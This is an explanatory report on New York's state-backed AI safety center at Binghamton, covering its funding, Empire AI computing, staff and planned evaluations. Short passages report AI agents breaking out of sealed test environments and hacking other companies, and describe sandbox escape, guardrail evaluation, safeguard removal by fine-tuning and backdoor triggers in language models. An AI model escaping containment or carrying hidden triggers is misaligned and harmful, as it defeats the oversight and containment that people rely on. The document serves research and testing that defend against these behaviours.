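# The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University

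## What has New York set up, and why?

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (NYCAIRR) is a state-backed research center at Binghamton University, a campus of the State University of New York (SUNY) in upstate Broome County. Governor Kathy Hochul launched it on 10 November 2026. Its tasks are to test the most powerful artificial intelligence systems independently of the companies that build them, do scientific research on AI, and train specialists in AI safety. Donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, gave $30 million toward it. Its researchers will use the computers of Empire AI, the state's $500 million public-private computing initiative for university research.

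Hochul's office put testing first in its press release, which SUNY reposted as *Governor Hochul Declares NY Will Lead the Nation in AI Science* (2026). The office promised that more than 80 researchers from around the state would evaluate advanced AI systems and safety frameworks, the documents in which large AI developers say how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. According to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026), the researchers will ask whether a system is secure and whether it can be manipulated, produce dangerous results or compromise privacy.

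The research program is wider than safety. Spangler (2026) reported in Newsday's *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* that it would cover how AI systems work, how to make them behave as intended, and how scientists can use AI to make discoveries. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*, from the local news site FingerLakes1.com (2026), reported that the state plans to recruit in fields including the mathematical limits of AI, formal verification (proving that a system meets a written specification), hardware security, biosecurity, and the behavior of complex systems that act on their own. The researchers are also supposed to produce measurements and standards that policymakers can use.

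There is much less to report about the training. Spangler describes the center as training AI safety experts. Some months earlier, Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* promised opportunities for postdoctoral fellows and graduate students, and a chance for undergraduates to take part in research. Neither Spangler nor the university named a degree program or said how many places there would be.

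### Frontier models, evaluations and open weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its day. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) sets safety and reporting duties for frontier developers from 1 January 2027. Because "most capable" is too vague for a statute, the act relies on the amount of computing used in training. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model that people can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. More capable models usually take more computing to train, but the models above this threshold may not be exactly the most capable ones.

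An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Some evaluations measure what the model can do. For example, testers might give it a mock company network and record how far it breaks in. Others check whether its safeguards hold when testers ask, in many disguised ways, for help it is supposed to refuse. An evaluation counts as independent when the developer neither employs nor directs the testers.

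An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the very large set of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds. Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model and examine its internals. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and outsiders normally send it questions and get answers back. The center's researchers could load an open-weight model onto Empire AI's machines without the developer's help, but they would need the developer to give them access to the internals of a closed one.

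### From January to November

Hochul first announced the center on 21 January 2026. The Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) led with the $30 million gift, the largest academic gift in Binghamton's history, and $25 million from SUNY for research capital. The center was then called the Center for AI Responsibility and Research, and it would do "foundational technical research into safety, security, and transparency" of AI models. SUNY and Binghamton would immediately begin a national search for its leaders.

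Over the following months, the state turned its attention to overseeing the companies. In July Hochul signed an executive order that halted construction of large data centers for a year. On 21 September, at a news conference in Manhattan, she introduced Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer, as the first full-time employee of the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), the state office that administers the RAISE Act. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Hochul also said the state could look into an AI "kill switch", a means of shutting a system down. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, traced that idea to California and described it as part of a wider push for regulation while Congress failed to act. Spangler's account of the news conference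 is about DIGIT and the law and does not mention the center.

On 10 November, Hochul launched the center and DIGIT opened the portal where large frontier developers must register. They have until 1 January to do so, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026).

It is less clear when the center will start its own work, and neither Newsday nor News 12 reported a date for a first test. January would be a natural time to start, since the developers' duties under the RAISE Act begin then, but that deadline applies only to them.

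### Was testing part of the plan in January?

The January announcement tied the center only loosely to testing AI systems. Only Secunda, the lead donor, spoke of testing, calling for "independent, rigorous research that can test systems" and explain how advanced models behave in real settings. Hochul called the center "an independent arm of research" and singled out AI in the public sector. Neither they nor the seven officials and the SUNY Board of Trustees who added their congratulations mentioned frontier systems or proposed to check particular companies' products.

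In its own descriptions of the center from the first half of the year, Binghamton also gave little indication that it would be an outside tester of models such as OpenAI's or Google's newest. By March the university had listed four pillars for the center: safety and security; transparency and interpretability, which is the study of how AI systems arrive at their results; repeatable science; and values alignment, meaning work to keep systems within ethical guidelines. Better evaluation of AI systems was one aim of the transparency work, but the university's examples of AI research already under way on campus were projects such as detecting AI-generated content, studying online hate speech and building service robots for people with impaired vision. In June, on the center's home page, *AI Responsibility and Research*, the university still described it as one of the country's first centers for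 "ethical AI research" and listed its main concerns as technical work on safety and security, recruitment, and research partnerships.

By November, independent testing of frontier systems had become the first of the center's tasks. It was an addition, at least as an official purpose, although it grew from something the main donor had wanted from the beginning. In January, "independent" had described a research center at a public university, but in November it described the tests, and the testers were to be independent of the AI industry.

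The center also became a statewide body. The January plan was to hire leaders and affiliated faculty for a team at Binghamton, and in June the university still described the center as a hub for the SUNY system. Under the November plan, researchers will stay at their home institutions around the state, FingerLakes1.com reported. The interim leaders come from two private universities, Cornell and Columbia.

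### The state's reasons

Hochul gave the main reason for testing: "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word." Her argument is sensible even if the companies are honest. A developer that tests its own model has a financial interest in the result, and even a scrupulous one can miss problems it did not think to look for. If a public body can repeat the test or run a different one, the public has evidence besides the developer's assurance.

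Several incidents in 2026 strengthened the argument. Spangler reported that AI developers' own agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. The incidents added to worries about how autonomous the models had become.

They are a good reason to want a second set of testers, and also a warning to the center, whose researchers will have to contain the systems they study at least as well as the developers did. Spangler also reported that Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, said it had found and blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons. That is reassuring if true, but it bears on Hochul's point because the account came from the company, and outsiders have had to accept such statements on trust. Some of the industry's leaders were also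 uneasy, and in early September executives of several major AI companies had called for an industrywide slowdown in development.

Hochul also cited federal inaction as a reason for the center, saying at its launch that New York was acting "while the federal government fails to act". In September she had called President Donald Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". Trump has called the worst-case scenarios about AI a "hoax" and has warned that too much regulation would help China. A White House official responded to Hochul's September remarks, telling Newsday that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation and that the most restrictive states should not set national policy.

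Hochul's charge that the federal government has failed to act is fair on legislation, since Congress has passed no law for frontier developers comparable to the RAISE Act. It is too sweeping on testing, because the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates advanced models. The White House would also dispute that light regulation is a failure to act, since its policy is to regulate lightly and to keep states from regulating more heavily.

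The center's stated purposes have always gone beyond safety. Much of the January announcement was about hopes for jobs, talent and New York's standing in AI research, and in November Hochul's office still wrote of advancing innovation and security together.

### What exists in early December 2026

The center's interim co-directors are Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, Columbia University's executive vice president for research. Two weeks after the launch, Keswani (2026), a student journalist at Columbia, described a statewide initiative of more than 80 researchers in *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety*. That number is best read as a target, because Hochul's office wrote at the launch that Morrisett and Wing "will bring together" the scientists. The national recruiting drive is also still a plan. Gilman, the September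 hire, works for DIGIT and is not on the center's staff.

Binghamton chose 4736 Vestal Parkway as the center's temporary home. In a Q&A, the university said it was still seeking state money for a permanent research building on campus. It also said that the center is not a data center and would have no impact on local resources. Empire AI's first machines are across the state, at the University at Buffalo.

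The center has held at least one event. Binghamton University's *Fall Summit* announced an invitation-only meeting for researchers, government officials and industry partners on 12–14 November, beginning two days after the launch. On 23 November the university published an article about an AI conference for the center, which Targeted News Service redistributed under the headline "AI conference gathers experts to sharpen focus for new research center". The headline suggests that the center's leaders were still deciding what it should work on, as one would expect 13 days after its launch.

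There is no sign yet that the center has tested a model. It has a website, and by 28 November the university had posted four items on its news page, *Press Releases from the Center of AI Responsibility and Research*: the governor's two announcements, the gift and the conference. None of them concerns an evaluation of a model. When Hochul's office launched the center, it did not name a model that the researchers would test first.

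Governor Hochul said at the launch that further proposals to expand New York's AI safety laws would follow within weeks. On 24 November, while signing a ban on toys with AI chatbots, she said that AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address, the annual speech in which the governor sets out an agenda for the year (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

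## Who pays for the center, and how much computing power will it have?

Announced funding for the center itself totals $55 million, with $30 million from gifts and $25 million from SUNY. Binghamton University described the gifts as operating money for the center's leaders, faculty researchers and research, and the $25 million as capital for a building and equipment. The state also provides operating and capital support, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*, which gave no amount.

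Secunda, the lead donor, is a Binghamton alumnus and chairs Empire AI's board. The Office of Governor Hochul did not name the other donors in January. The SUNY money took longer to settle. Earlier in 2026, Binghamton still called it a "proposed" investment by the governor and the legislature, but by November it had become an initial SUNY research investment. As a condition of the capital commitment, Binghamton agreed to rebrand itself more closely under the SUNY name.

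Neither the state nor the university has published how many years any of this money is meant to last. If the center spent the $30 million evenly over five years, it would have $6 million a year, or $75,000 for each of 80 researchers. That would not cover a senior computer scientist's salary, let alone assistants and equipment. The center can afford the plan only if most of the researchers stay on their own universities' payrolls and the center pays for part of their time, or if the state's unspecified operating support turns out to be large.

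### Empire AI's members and money

The center gets its computing power from Empire AI, which has a separate and much larger budget. Hochul proposed Empire AI in January 2024, and the legislature approved it that April in the state budget for fiscal year 2025. It was meant to let universities share a machine that none of them could afford alone. The University at Buffalo (2025) listed seven founding members: SUNY, the City University of New York, Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the Flatiron Institute, the research arm of the Simons Foundation. Three more joined in 2025: Mount Sinai's Icahn School of Medicine, the Rochester Institute of Technology and the University of Rochester.

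The original package was worth over $400 million. Caribbean Life's *Hochul seeks to make NY a global leader in artificial intelligence* breaks this down into a $250 million state capital grant, $25 million from SUNY over ten years, and more than $125 million from the founding institutions and private partners, including the Simons Foundation and Secunda. In 2025 Hochul proposed another $90 million. BABL AI's *Governor Hochul Expands Empire AI Consortium with $90 Million Investment* reports a further $50 million in private money from the new members and $25 million in SUNY operating funds over the next decade.

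In June 2025 CNYBJ, a Central New York business journal, put the total at more than $500 million, including up to $340 million in state capital (the original $250 million plus the $90 million). The parts add up to about $565 million, or $540 million if SUNY's ten-year contribution in 2025 was the same $25 million as the year before. The $500 million that Hochul mentions alongside the center is a budget for computers and the buildings that house them, spread over many years and ten institutions, and the center is one more user of those computers.

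### Three machines

Empire AI is building its computing power in three phases, all at the University at Buffalo. Money from the Simons Foundation made the first machine, Alpha, possible, and it began running in October 2024. According to *Empire AI*, Columbia University's guide for its researchers, Alpha started with 13 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Since an upgrade in late 2025, Alpha has had 24 servers and 192 GPUs, a quarter of them the newer H200 model.

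Beta, the second machine, cost $40 million and came fully online in August 2026. It has 288 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in four racks, plus 60 servers with ordinary processors for preparing data and other scientific computing. According to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026), Beta has 11 times Alpha's capacity for training AI models and 40 times its capacity for running them. Harrison (2025), in *Alpha + Beta hardware (fall 2025)*, a page on Empire AI's support site, had expected up to about 7 times the capacity for training and 20 times for running. The chips' rated speeds in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, support Harrison's figure of 7 if Beta is compared with Alpha as it first opened.

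The third phase, Gamma, is still under construction. Hochul broke ground for its building on the university's North Campus on 19 November, nine days after launching the center. Obando (2026) reported in *Gilbane breaks ground on $74.5M Empire AI New York data center* that the building would use up to five megawatts at first and is exempt from the state's moratorium on new data centers, which does not cover facilities used mainly for research. The design allows for up to 15 megawatts, according to Buffalo Rising's *Local Contractors Wanted for $74.5 Million Empire AI Project at UB* (2026).

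Gamma's opening date has slipped more than once. Empire AI originally planned to open its permanent center in 2026, a SUNY researcher recalled in Empire Report New York's *Empire AI is Essential Lifeline for Academic Research*. In August 2026 Hochul's office expected the building to be complete by the end of 2027. UBNow's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026) says operations will start in late summer 2028. The Binghamton center will therefore have to use Alpha and Beta, which have 480 GPUs between them, for its first year and a half or more.

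### How researchers get time

They will also have to share those GPUs. Empire AI measures use in service units. An hour on one Alpha GPU uses one unit, and an hour on one Beta GPU uses two. Each member institution has 700,000 units a year, enough to use all of Beta for about 50 days. Each unit costs 50 cents, so a Beta GPU costs $1 an hour, and Columbia pays half of that for its own researchers.

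At Columbia, only full-time researchers who are eligible to lead projects may apply. A new project can request up to 2,000 units, enough to run eight Beta GPUs for about five days, and can request more later. A project that uses up its allocation moves to a free, low-priority queue, where other jobs can interrupt its own. Researchers can get priority at double the usual rate.

The center does not appear to have a reserved share of computing time. Since its researchers will stay at their home institutions, they could apply through those institutions as their colleagues do. That may be good enough for basic research, but testing is more urgent. A safety evaluation of a new model is most useful before the model's release or, failing that, in the first days after it, and Beta already had more than 300 projects lined up when it opened. A modest reserved allocation with priority might help the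 center more than a bigger machine in 2028.

Security could be another constraint. Columbia warns its researchers that Empire AI is not yet certified for sensitive data such as patient records, though it expects part of the system to qualify by late 2026 or early 2027. A company that lent the center an unreleased model would presumably want protection at least as strict.

### "The highest computing power anywhere outside the private sector"

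That is how Hochul described what the center's researchers would have, adding, "Nobody can top this," as quoted in Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026).

The statement is wrong. The US government's El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has more than 44,000 AMD accelerators and can do about 60 times as many 16-bit operations per second as Beta, by the manufacturers' ratings. El Capitan is mainly for nuclear weapons work, so AI safety researchers may have no chance of using it. But Britain's Isambard-AI, a publicly funded machine at the University of Bristol, was built for AI research. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the same generation as Alpha's and about seven times Beta's rated speed. Given that speed, Hochul's 2026 State of the State agenda was also wrong to claim that Beta would make Empire AI the world's most advanced academic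 supercomputer.

In August, Hochul's office made the narrower claim that Beta was the most powerful academic research computer in the United States. This is much more plausible, although it depends on what counts as academic. It is also unlikely to stay true for long, because the University of Texas at Austin designed its Horizon supercomputer, planned for 2026, to have about 4,000 Blackwell GPUs. American universities' machines have generally been small by industry standards. HPCwire's *UAlbany Unveils $16.5M AI Supercomputer to Boost Research Across SUNY* (2024) described a system at one SUNY campus with 192 GPUs, as many as Alpha has today, as one of the most advanced at any US university.

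A Blackwell GPU and its share of the rack draw a little under two kilowatts, so Gamma could run about 2,700 GPUs on five megawatts or about 8,000 on 15 megawatts. At least at the larger size, that would put Empire AI ahead of Isambard-AI as it stands now, but El Capitan would still be about twice as fast.

Commercial data centers have far more computing power. The AI company xAI opened its Colossus site in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 GPUs of the same generation as Alpha's, and roughly 110 times the combined rated speed of Alpha and Beta. Companies have since built much larger data centers.

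### How long would Empire AI need for 10^26 operations?

The RAISE Act's threshold for a frontier model, 10^26 operations in training, is a convenient benchmark for a machine's computing power. The time a machine needs to reach it is the number of operations divided by the machine's actual speed. That speed is the number of chips times each chip's rated speed times utilization, the fraction of the rated speed that a long training run achieves.

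Harrison gave Beta's speed as 1.44 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.44 × 10^18 operations a second. That matches Nvidia's rating for a special mode in which the chip skips some of the multiplications by zero. Ordinary training rarely benefits from it, so the realistic rating is half as high, or about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second for each of the 288 GPUs. A utilization of 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job. So:

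- 288 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.9 × 10^17 operations per second
- 10^26 ÷ (2.9 × 10^17) ≈ 3.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about 11 years

Adding Alpha would cut this to just under nine years. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast but harder to do without making the model worse, would cut the time on Beta alone to five and a half years. These figures assume that nobody else uses the machine. At the same utilization, the original Colossus would need about a month.

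Empire AI therefore cannot produce a frontier model, and New York has not proposed that it should. The center's job is to test models that others have trained, which takes far less computing power than training them.

### Why testing is cheaper, and where it is not

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. Training takes about six, because the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter. The amount of text differs even more, since developers train large models on tens of trillions of tokens, while a test may need only millions or billions.

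Many large models reduce computation by using only some of their parameters for each token. A hypothetical open-weight model of this kind, with one trillion parameters and 50 billion used per token, would fill a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. Each Beta GPU has about 190 gigabytes, so six could just hold the model, and eight would leave memory free for running it. With eight GPUs per copy, Beta could run 36 copies at once.

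A cautious guess is that each group of eight GPUs produces 2,000 tokens a second. The table uses that rate and Empire AI's price of $1 per Beta GPU-hour to compare two tests of this model with two training runs.

| Job | Size | Beta GPU-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question test: 1,000 questions, 10 attempts each, 10,000 tokens per attempt | 100 million tokens | 110 | $110 |
| Agent test: 100 long tasks, 20 attempts each, 5 million tokens per attempt | 10 billion tokens | 11,000 | $11,000 |
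| Training a small model for an experiment | 10^22 operations | 2,800 | $2,800 |
| Training a model at the RAISE Act's threshold | 10^26 operations | 28 million | $28 million |

The question test would easily fit within a new Columbia project's first allocation. It takes about 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold. It would use more than a ten-millionth of the GPU time of a training run at the threshold, because a chip that generates text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. A single training run at the threshold would cost almost as much as the donors gave, even at Empire AI's low price.

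The agent test takes a hundred times as many GPU-hours as the question test because an agent may work for hours on one task, writing code, running it, reading the errors and trying again, and every step adds tokens. The 11,000 GPU-hours would be only about 3% of one institution's yearly share, but a center that ran several kinds of task on every important model would soon use a noticeable part of that share.

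Testing for rare behavior takes even more computing power. If a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of 100, testers who make 100 attempts have a 37% chance of never seeing it. They need about 300 attempts to cut that chance to 5%. For something that happens once in 10,000 attempts, they need about 30,000 to reach the same 5%, which is easy with short questions but infeasible with day-long tasks.

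Some tests also require changing the model. For example, testers may train an open-weight model further on harmful examples to find out whether someone could remove its safeguards. Adjusting all trillion parameters by the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which requires about 86 Beta GPUs, nearly a third of the machine. Methods that adjust only a small set of added parameters need fewer GPUs, and an attacker would probably use them too, so testers don't always have to adjust the full model.

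These prices do not apply to closed models, which run on their developers' computers. The center would have to pay the developer for each token or persuade it to waive the charge. Empire AI's GPUs would be of little help, except for running the simulated networks and other environments in which an agent works. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, the question test would cost $1,000 and the agent test $100,000. Sixty agent tests would use up the $6 million that the gifts would provide in a year if they had to last five years.

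## Who will do the work, and what is Binghamton University's part?

Greg Morrisett and Jeannette Wing, the center's interim co-directors, are known for research on proving that software behaves as it should. Morrisett works on programming languages and security. Wing works on formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind formal verification. Neither is known for building or testing large language models, but some of their older work is closely related to the work the center will do.

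### The co-directors' research

In the late 1990s, Morrisett and colleagues at Cornell developed typed assembly language. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, normally discards information about which values are numbers and which are memory addresses. Their compiler kept that information, so a small separate checker could confirm before a program ran that it would not misuse memory, and nobody had to trust the compiler or the programmer. Hochul similarly wants the public not to have to trust AI companies, although a language model's parameters come with no comparable information to check.

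A later project of Morrisett's is more directly relevant to AI agents. At the launch, according to Hell Gate, he gave keeping agents from escaping their sandboxes and finding the best way to evaluate the guardrails that companies put on their models as two examples of what the center would work on. A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to keep a program away from everything outside it. In 2012 Morrisett and four colleagues published RockSalt, a checker for the sandbox in which Google's Chrome browser ran downloaded machine code. Google's own checker read each program in advance and rejected any that might break the sandbox's rules, but the instruction set of ordinary PC processors is so complicated that it was easy to make a mistake in the checker, which could have let a harmful program escape. Morrisett's team wrote a formal model of part of that instruction set, generated most of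 a new checker from a short description of the rules, and used a proof assistant to prove that programs the new checker accepted would stay in the sandbox. The new checker was also smaller and faster than Google's.

An AI agent is harder to contain because it usually needs a whole operating system, a set of tools and often network access. A proof about machine instructions would not stop it from using a password that someone left in a file. But the method of keeping the trusted part small and proving as much as possible about it still applies, and the center will need it for its own test environments.

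Wing spent much of her career at Carnegie Mellon University and later ran the computer science directorate of the National Science Foundation and Microsoft's basic research laboratories. In 2002 Wing, Oleg Sheyner and colleagues published a way to list the routes an intruder could use to break into a network. They entered the network's machines, connections and known weaknesses into a model checker, a program that searches every state a system can reach, and used it to test the claim that the intruder could never reach a given target. Each counterexample was a possible attack. Testers who run an AI agent on a mock company network could use such a list to see which routes the agent found and which it missed, though a good agent may also find routes that aren't on the list.

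Wing's essay *Trustworthy AI* (2021) asks how far formal methods can go with machine learning. In conventional verification, one proves a statement of the form

E, M ⊨ P

which means that a system M, running in an environment E, has the property P. For a trained model, Wing proposes replacing E with D, a description of the data that the model will meet in use. Both M and D then cause trouble. The model's behavior is a matter of probabilities, so P may hold only most of the time. And the verifier must describe data that nobody has seen yet, without assuming that it will resemble the training data. Wing presented these as research questions and did not claim to have solved them.

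P is also a problem for the center. In Keswani's article on her appointment, Wing spoke of ensuring that AI "will do no harm", a reasonable aim but far too vague to prove. Researchers have mostly verified networks much smaller than frontier models, and narrower properties, such as that a slight change to an image will not change its label. In its first years the center will therefore have to rely on experiments for most of what it says about frontier models. The directors' specialties will probably help more with security and containment.

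Both directors already have large jobs, one as the dean of a campus and the other as the head of research at a major university. In January the state promised a national search for leaders, which has not yet produced a permanent director.

### Will the center employ 80 scientists?

Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026), a summary of Columbia's announcement, says that the center will draw on the expertise of more than 80 researchers, who will work from their home institutions. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* calls the arrangement a statewide network. Hell Gate reported that the center would "employ" about 80 scientists, but that is probably the wrong word, because Columbia employs some of the researchers and the center's known budget could not cover 80 full salaries.

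A center like this usually pays for part of a professor's time. American professors commonly receive a nine-month salary and raise money for the summer from grants. If the center paid 80 professors for two summer months each, it would get about 13 person-years of work a year. At a nine-month salary of $200,000, that would cost about $3.6 million before benefits, or about 60% of the $6 million a year that the gifts would provide for five years. The state has not said how much time it expects from the "more than 80 researchers", so they could amount to a large institute or the equivalent of a small one.

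The network lets the center work with people who would never move to Binghamton, and call on a biologist for one test and a hardware specialist for another. The center can also start without waiting for faculty searches, which often take a year. That matters because Hell Gate reported that the center was "set to launch by the new year".

The disadvantage is that the researchers answer to their own universities. A director can't easily tell a tenured professor at another university to drop a paper and spend three weeks testing a new model. Each university has its own lawyers and its own rules on outside income and computer security, so a company that shares confidential material may have to satisfy several of them. Many computer scientists consult for AI companies or take research money from them, so the center will need a common rule for when a researcher must stay out of a test.

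### What "based at Binghamton" amounts to

Binghamton University's *New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* describes the center as "housed at" the university. Binghamton has the temporary office, the gift and the promised capital, and it hosted the November summit. The interim directors work in New York City, about a three-hour drive away, and the computers are in Buffalo. Binghamton is best described as the center's administrative home and one of its research sites, at least until the center recruits permanent staff.

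In January the university had a bigger role. SUNY (2026) presented the center as Binghamton's own and as the first independent AI research center at any American public university. Even then, this was true only on a narrow reading of "independent", because the University of California, Berkeley, also a public university, has had a Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studies AI safety, since 2016. In Binghamton University's *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (2026), the university's new president, Anne D'Alleva, said the center would combine research, ethical leadership and public engagement.

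Pipe Dream, Binghamton's student newspaper, reported that some students objected in comments on the university's Instagram post about the center, and that some of them thought the university should put student concerns such as campus dining first.

The university still claims a leading role. According to the subheading of its November article on the AI conference, as redistributed by Targeted News Service, the center's "new co-director" considered Binghamton "primed to lead innovation". A permanent director on campus and several new faculty posts would make that claim much more convincing. The earlier aim of recruiting people to Binghamton remains, but the statewide plan has made it less urgent.

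### Binghamton's own researchers

Most of Binghamton's relevant researchers work in its School of Computing or its department of electrical and computer engineering. Of the five researchers the university chose as examples, Zhaohan Xi, who studies the security of large AI models, is the closest match for the center's new task. In 2023 Xi and colleagues published a defense against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training so that a certain phrase makes the model give the attacker's answer. Their method hides some of the words in an input and measures how much the model's internal representation changes. Hiding a trigger tends to change the representation sharply, and the defender needs only a handful of clean examples for comparison. The team tested the method on language models far smaller than frontier models. Testers of frontier models would face the same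 problem on a larger scale, usually without knowing whether a trigger exists.

Shiqi Zhang works on robots and planning. *LLM+P* (2023), which Zhang wrote with colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin and elsewhere, used a language model to translate a problem from English into a formal planning language, gave it to a conventional planning program, and translated the solution back. This produced the best possible plan for most of the benchmark problems, while the language models of the time usually failed to find even a workable one by themselves. Models have improved a lot since then, but separating translation from planning is still useful for anyone who wants an agent whose plans a person can check.

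Yu Chen develops ways to detect fake media. Some of these use the faint hum that the electric grid leaves in recordings, which is hard to fake for a given time and place. Jeremy Blackburn measures how hatred and harassment spread online, and Thi Tran studies misinformation. Such research can show what people do with AI systems after release, which tests of the model alone easily miss.

Binghamton's work on processor security, which was not among the university's five examples, may be more useful to the center than some of the projects that were. In 2016 Dmitry Evtyushkin and Dmitry Ponomarev of Binghamton, with Nael Abu-Ghazaleh of the University of California, Riverside, showed that a program could locate an operating system's most protected code by observing how the processor predicted branches. The attack took about 60 milliseconds on an ordinary Intel chip. The center plans to recruit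 in hardware security, among other fields, and a machine that holds a company's unreleased model must withstand such attacks.

Before the center, Binghamton was also planning an Institute for AI and Society, with Blackburn as director. According to the university, the money was to come from its share of $5 million that the state divided among eight SUNY campuses. In the same account, Blackburn said that some experiments on social media data would have taken nearly 20 years on older hardware and could now take weeks on Empire AI. By January 2026 the university had ten approved projects on Empire AI's first machine, so some of its researchers already know the system the center will use.

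Binghamton has good people in security and in the social effects of technology, but it isn't one of the country's main centers for research on frontier models. It could not have staffed an 80-person testing program alone. KC Wang, the director of the School of Computing, said in Binghamton University's *Binghamton and AI* that the center would deal with "the foundational challenges behind AI technology" and make sure the public could trust its applications. That work would suit the university's strengths better than trying to test every new model.

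### Whom will the center train?

The training plan for postdoctoral fellows and students is still an outline. In its notice for the November summit, Binghamton University listed training among the things the meeting would "lay the groundwork" for. Secunda, the lead donor, had hoped in January for a national "talent pipeline".

Advancing AI for the Public Good, a separate program at Binghamton that could easily be mistaken for part of the center, is further along. It is a three-year, $900,000 project with four other SUNY campuses and two community colleges. It includes a free, non-credit online course on basic AI principles, uses at work and ethics. It will also fund ten weeks of summer research for students, with a $6,000 stipend, housing and travel. The program is worthwhile, and the summer places might interest a few students in safety research, but the course will not teach anyone to evaluate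 a frontier model.

For the first few years, the center could do more for its testing by hiring postdocs than by creating a degree. A doctorate in computer science takes about five or six years, so students who started in the fall of 2027 would finish in 2032 or 2033. Postdocs already have a doctorate and could contribute within months, particularly if they came from security or machine learning.

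### Can a university compete for these people?

Few AI safety specialists are available to hire. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's growth, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy. His count relies mainly on organizations that identify themselves with AI safety, so it misses many academics who study robustness, privacy or security. Even so, 80 specialists would be more than an eighth of the technical total. The center will have to fill most of its places with people from neighboring fields and train them in AI safety, so choosing two formal methods and security researchers as directors looks sensible.

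The pay gap between AI companies and universities is enormous at the top. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. That summer, according to The New York Times, Meta offered about $250 million over four years to a 24-year-old researcher who had recently left a doctoral program at the University of Washington. Few safety researchers get anything like that, but the gap is large for beginners too. Anthropic's fellowship for people entering safety research offered $3,850 a week in 2026, or about $200,000 a year. The National Institutes of Health's minimum salary for a new postdoc, a common benchmark at American universities, was about $62,000 in 2025.

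Anthropic has said that over 40% of its first group of fellows joined the company full time. The center's training programs will lead to jobs too. Sam Bowman, a senior researcher who led an alignment research group at New York University, went to Anthropic on leave in 2022 and stayed to lead safety work there. If the center's graduates also leave for companies, the state will still have added to the supply of AI safety specialists, which is one of its aims. But the center will have to keep replacing its testers, and a postdoc who hopes for a job at a company may hesitate to publish a harsh report on that company's model.

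The network protects the center from part of this competition. Most professors who wanted a company salary have had the chance to take one, and those who stayed value tenure, students, or the freedom to choose their own questions. The center needs only some of their time. It could also attract them by offering more computing power than their universities can and, if the companies agree, access to models that other academics can't examine.

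Engineers will be harder to find. Testing depends on people who can build a mock network, keep thousands of agent runs going and work out whether the model or the test caused a failure. Universities usually hire such people on short grants, with lower pay and status than professors, while AI companies want the same skills. With benefits adding 40% to salaries, $6 million a year would cover either 57 postdocs at $75,000 or 21 experienced engineers at $200,000, with nothing left for other expenses. The center should probably hire fewer trainees than it could afford and spend the difference on engineers with multiyear contracts.

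A public body can recruit some people from AI companies without matching their pay. The UK AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, far below what its candidates could earn at a leading developer, and has still hired from those companies. It could offer them early access to unreleased models and direct contact with government. The New York center has yet to show that it can offer early access to models, and recruiting people whose partners also need jobs is harder in Binghamton than in London. Letting researchers live elsewhere in the state is therefore one of the best decisions in the plan, even though it leaves the university with less of the center than it expected in January.

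## What will the center test, and how is a frontier model tested?

The center has announced what it will study but not how it will test AI models. Its launch material contains no test protocol (a written plan specifying which models to test, for which dangers and by which methods), and the center had not posted one on its news page by late November. For now, the best guides to its future tests are its research areas, its directors' remarks and the methods of established evaluators.

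### From research areas to tests

*New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* gives the fullest list of the center's announced areas: the mathematical limits of AI, formal verification, autonomous systems, hardware security and privacy, interpretability and alignment, and AI for science and biosecurity. The center also plans scientific applications in fields such as medicine and infrastructure, but these have little to do with testing AI models.

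Some of the areas lead directly to tests. Privacy researchers can check whether a model repeats personal details from its training text. Biosecurity researchers can check whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes a model safer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, has done this with open-weight models of proteins. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the filtering was effective but might not survive further training by someone who had downloaded the model. New York's center could do similar work without any company's permission.

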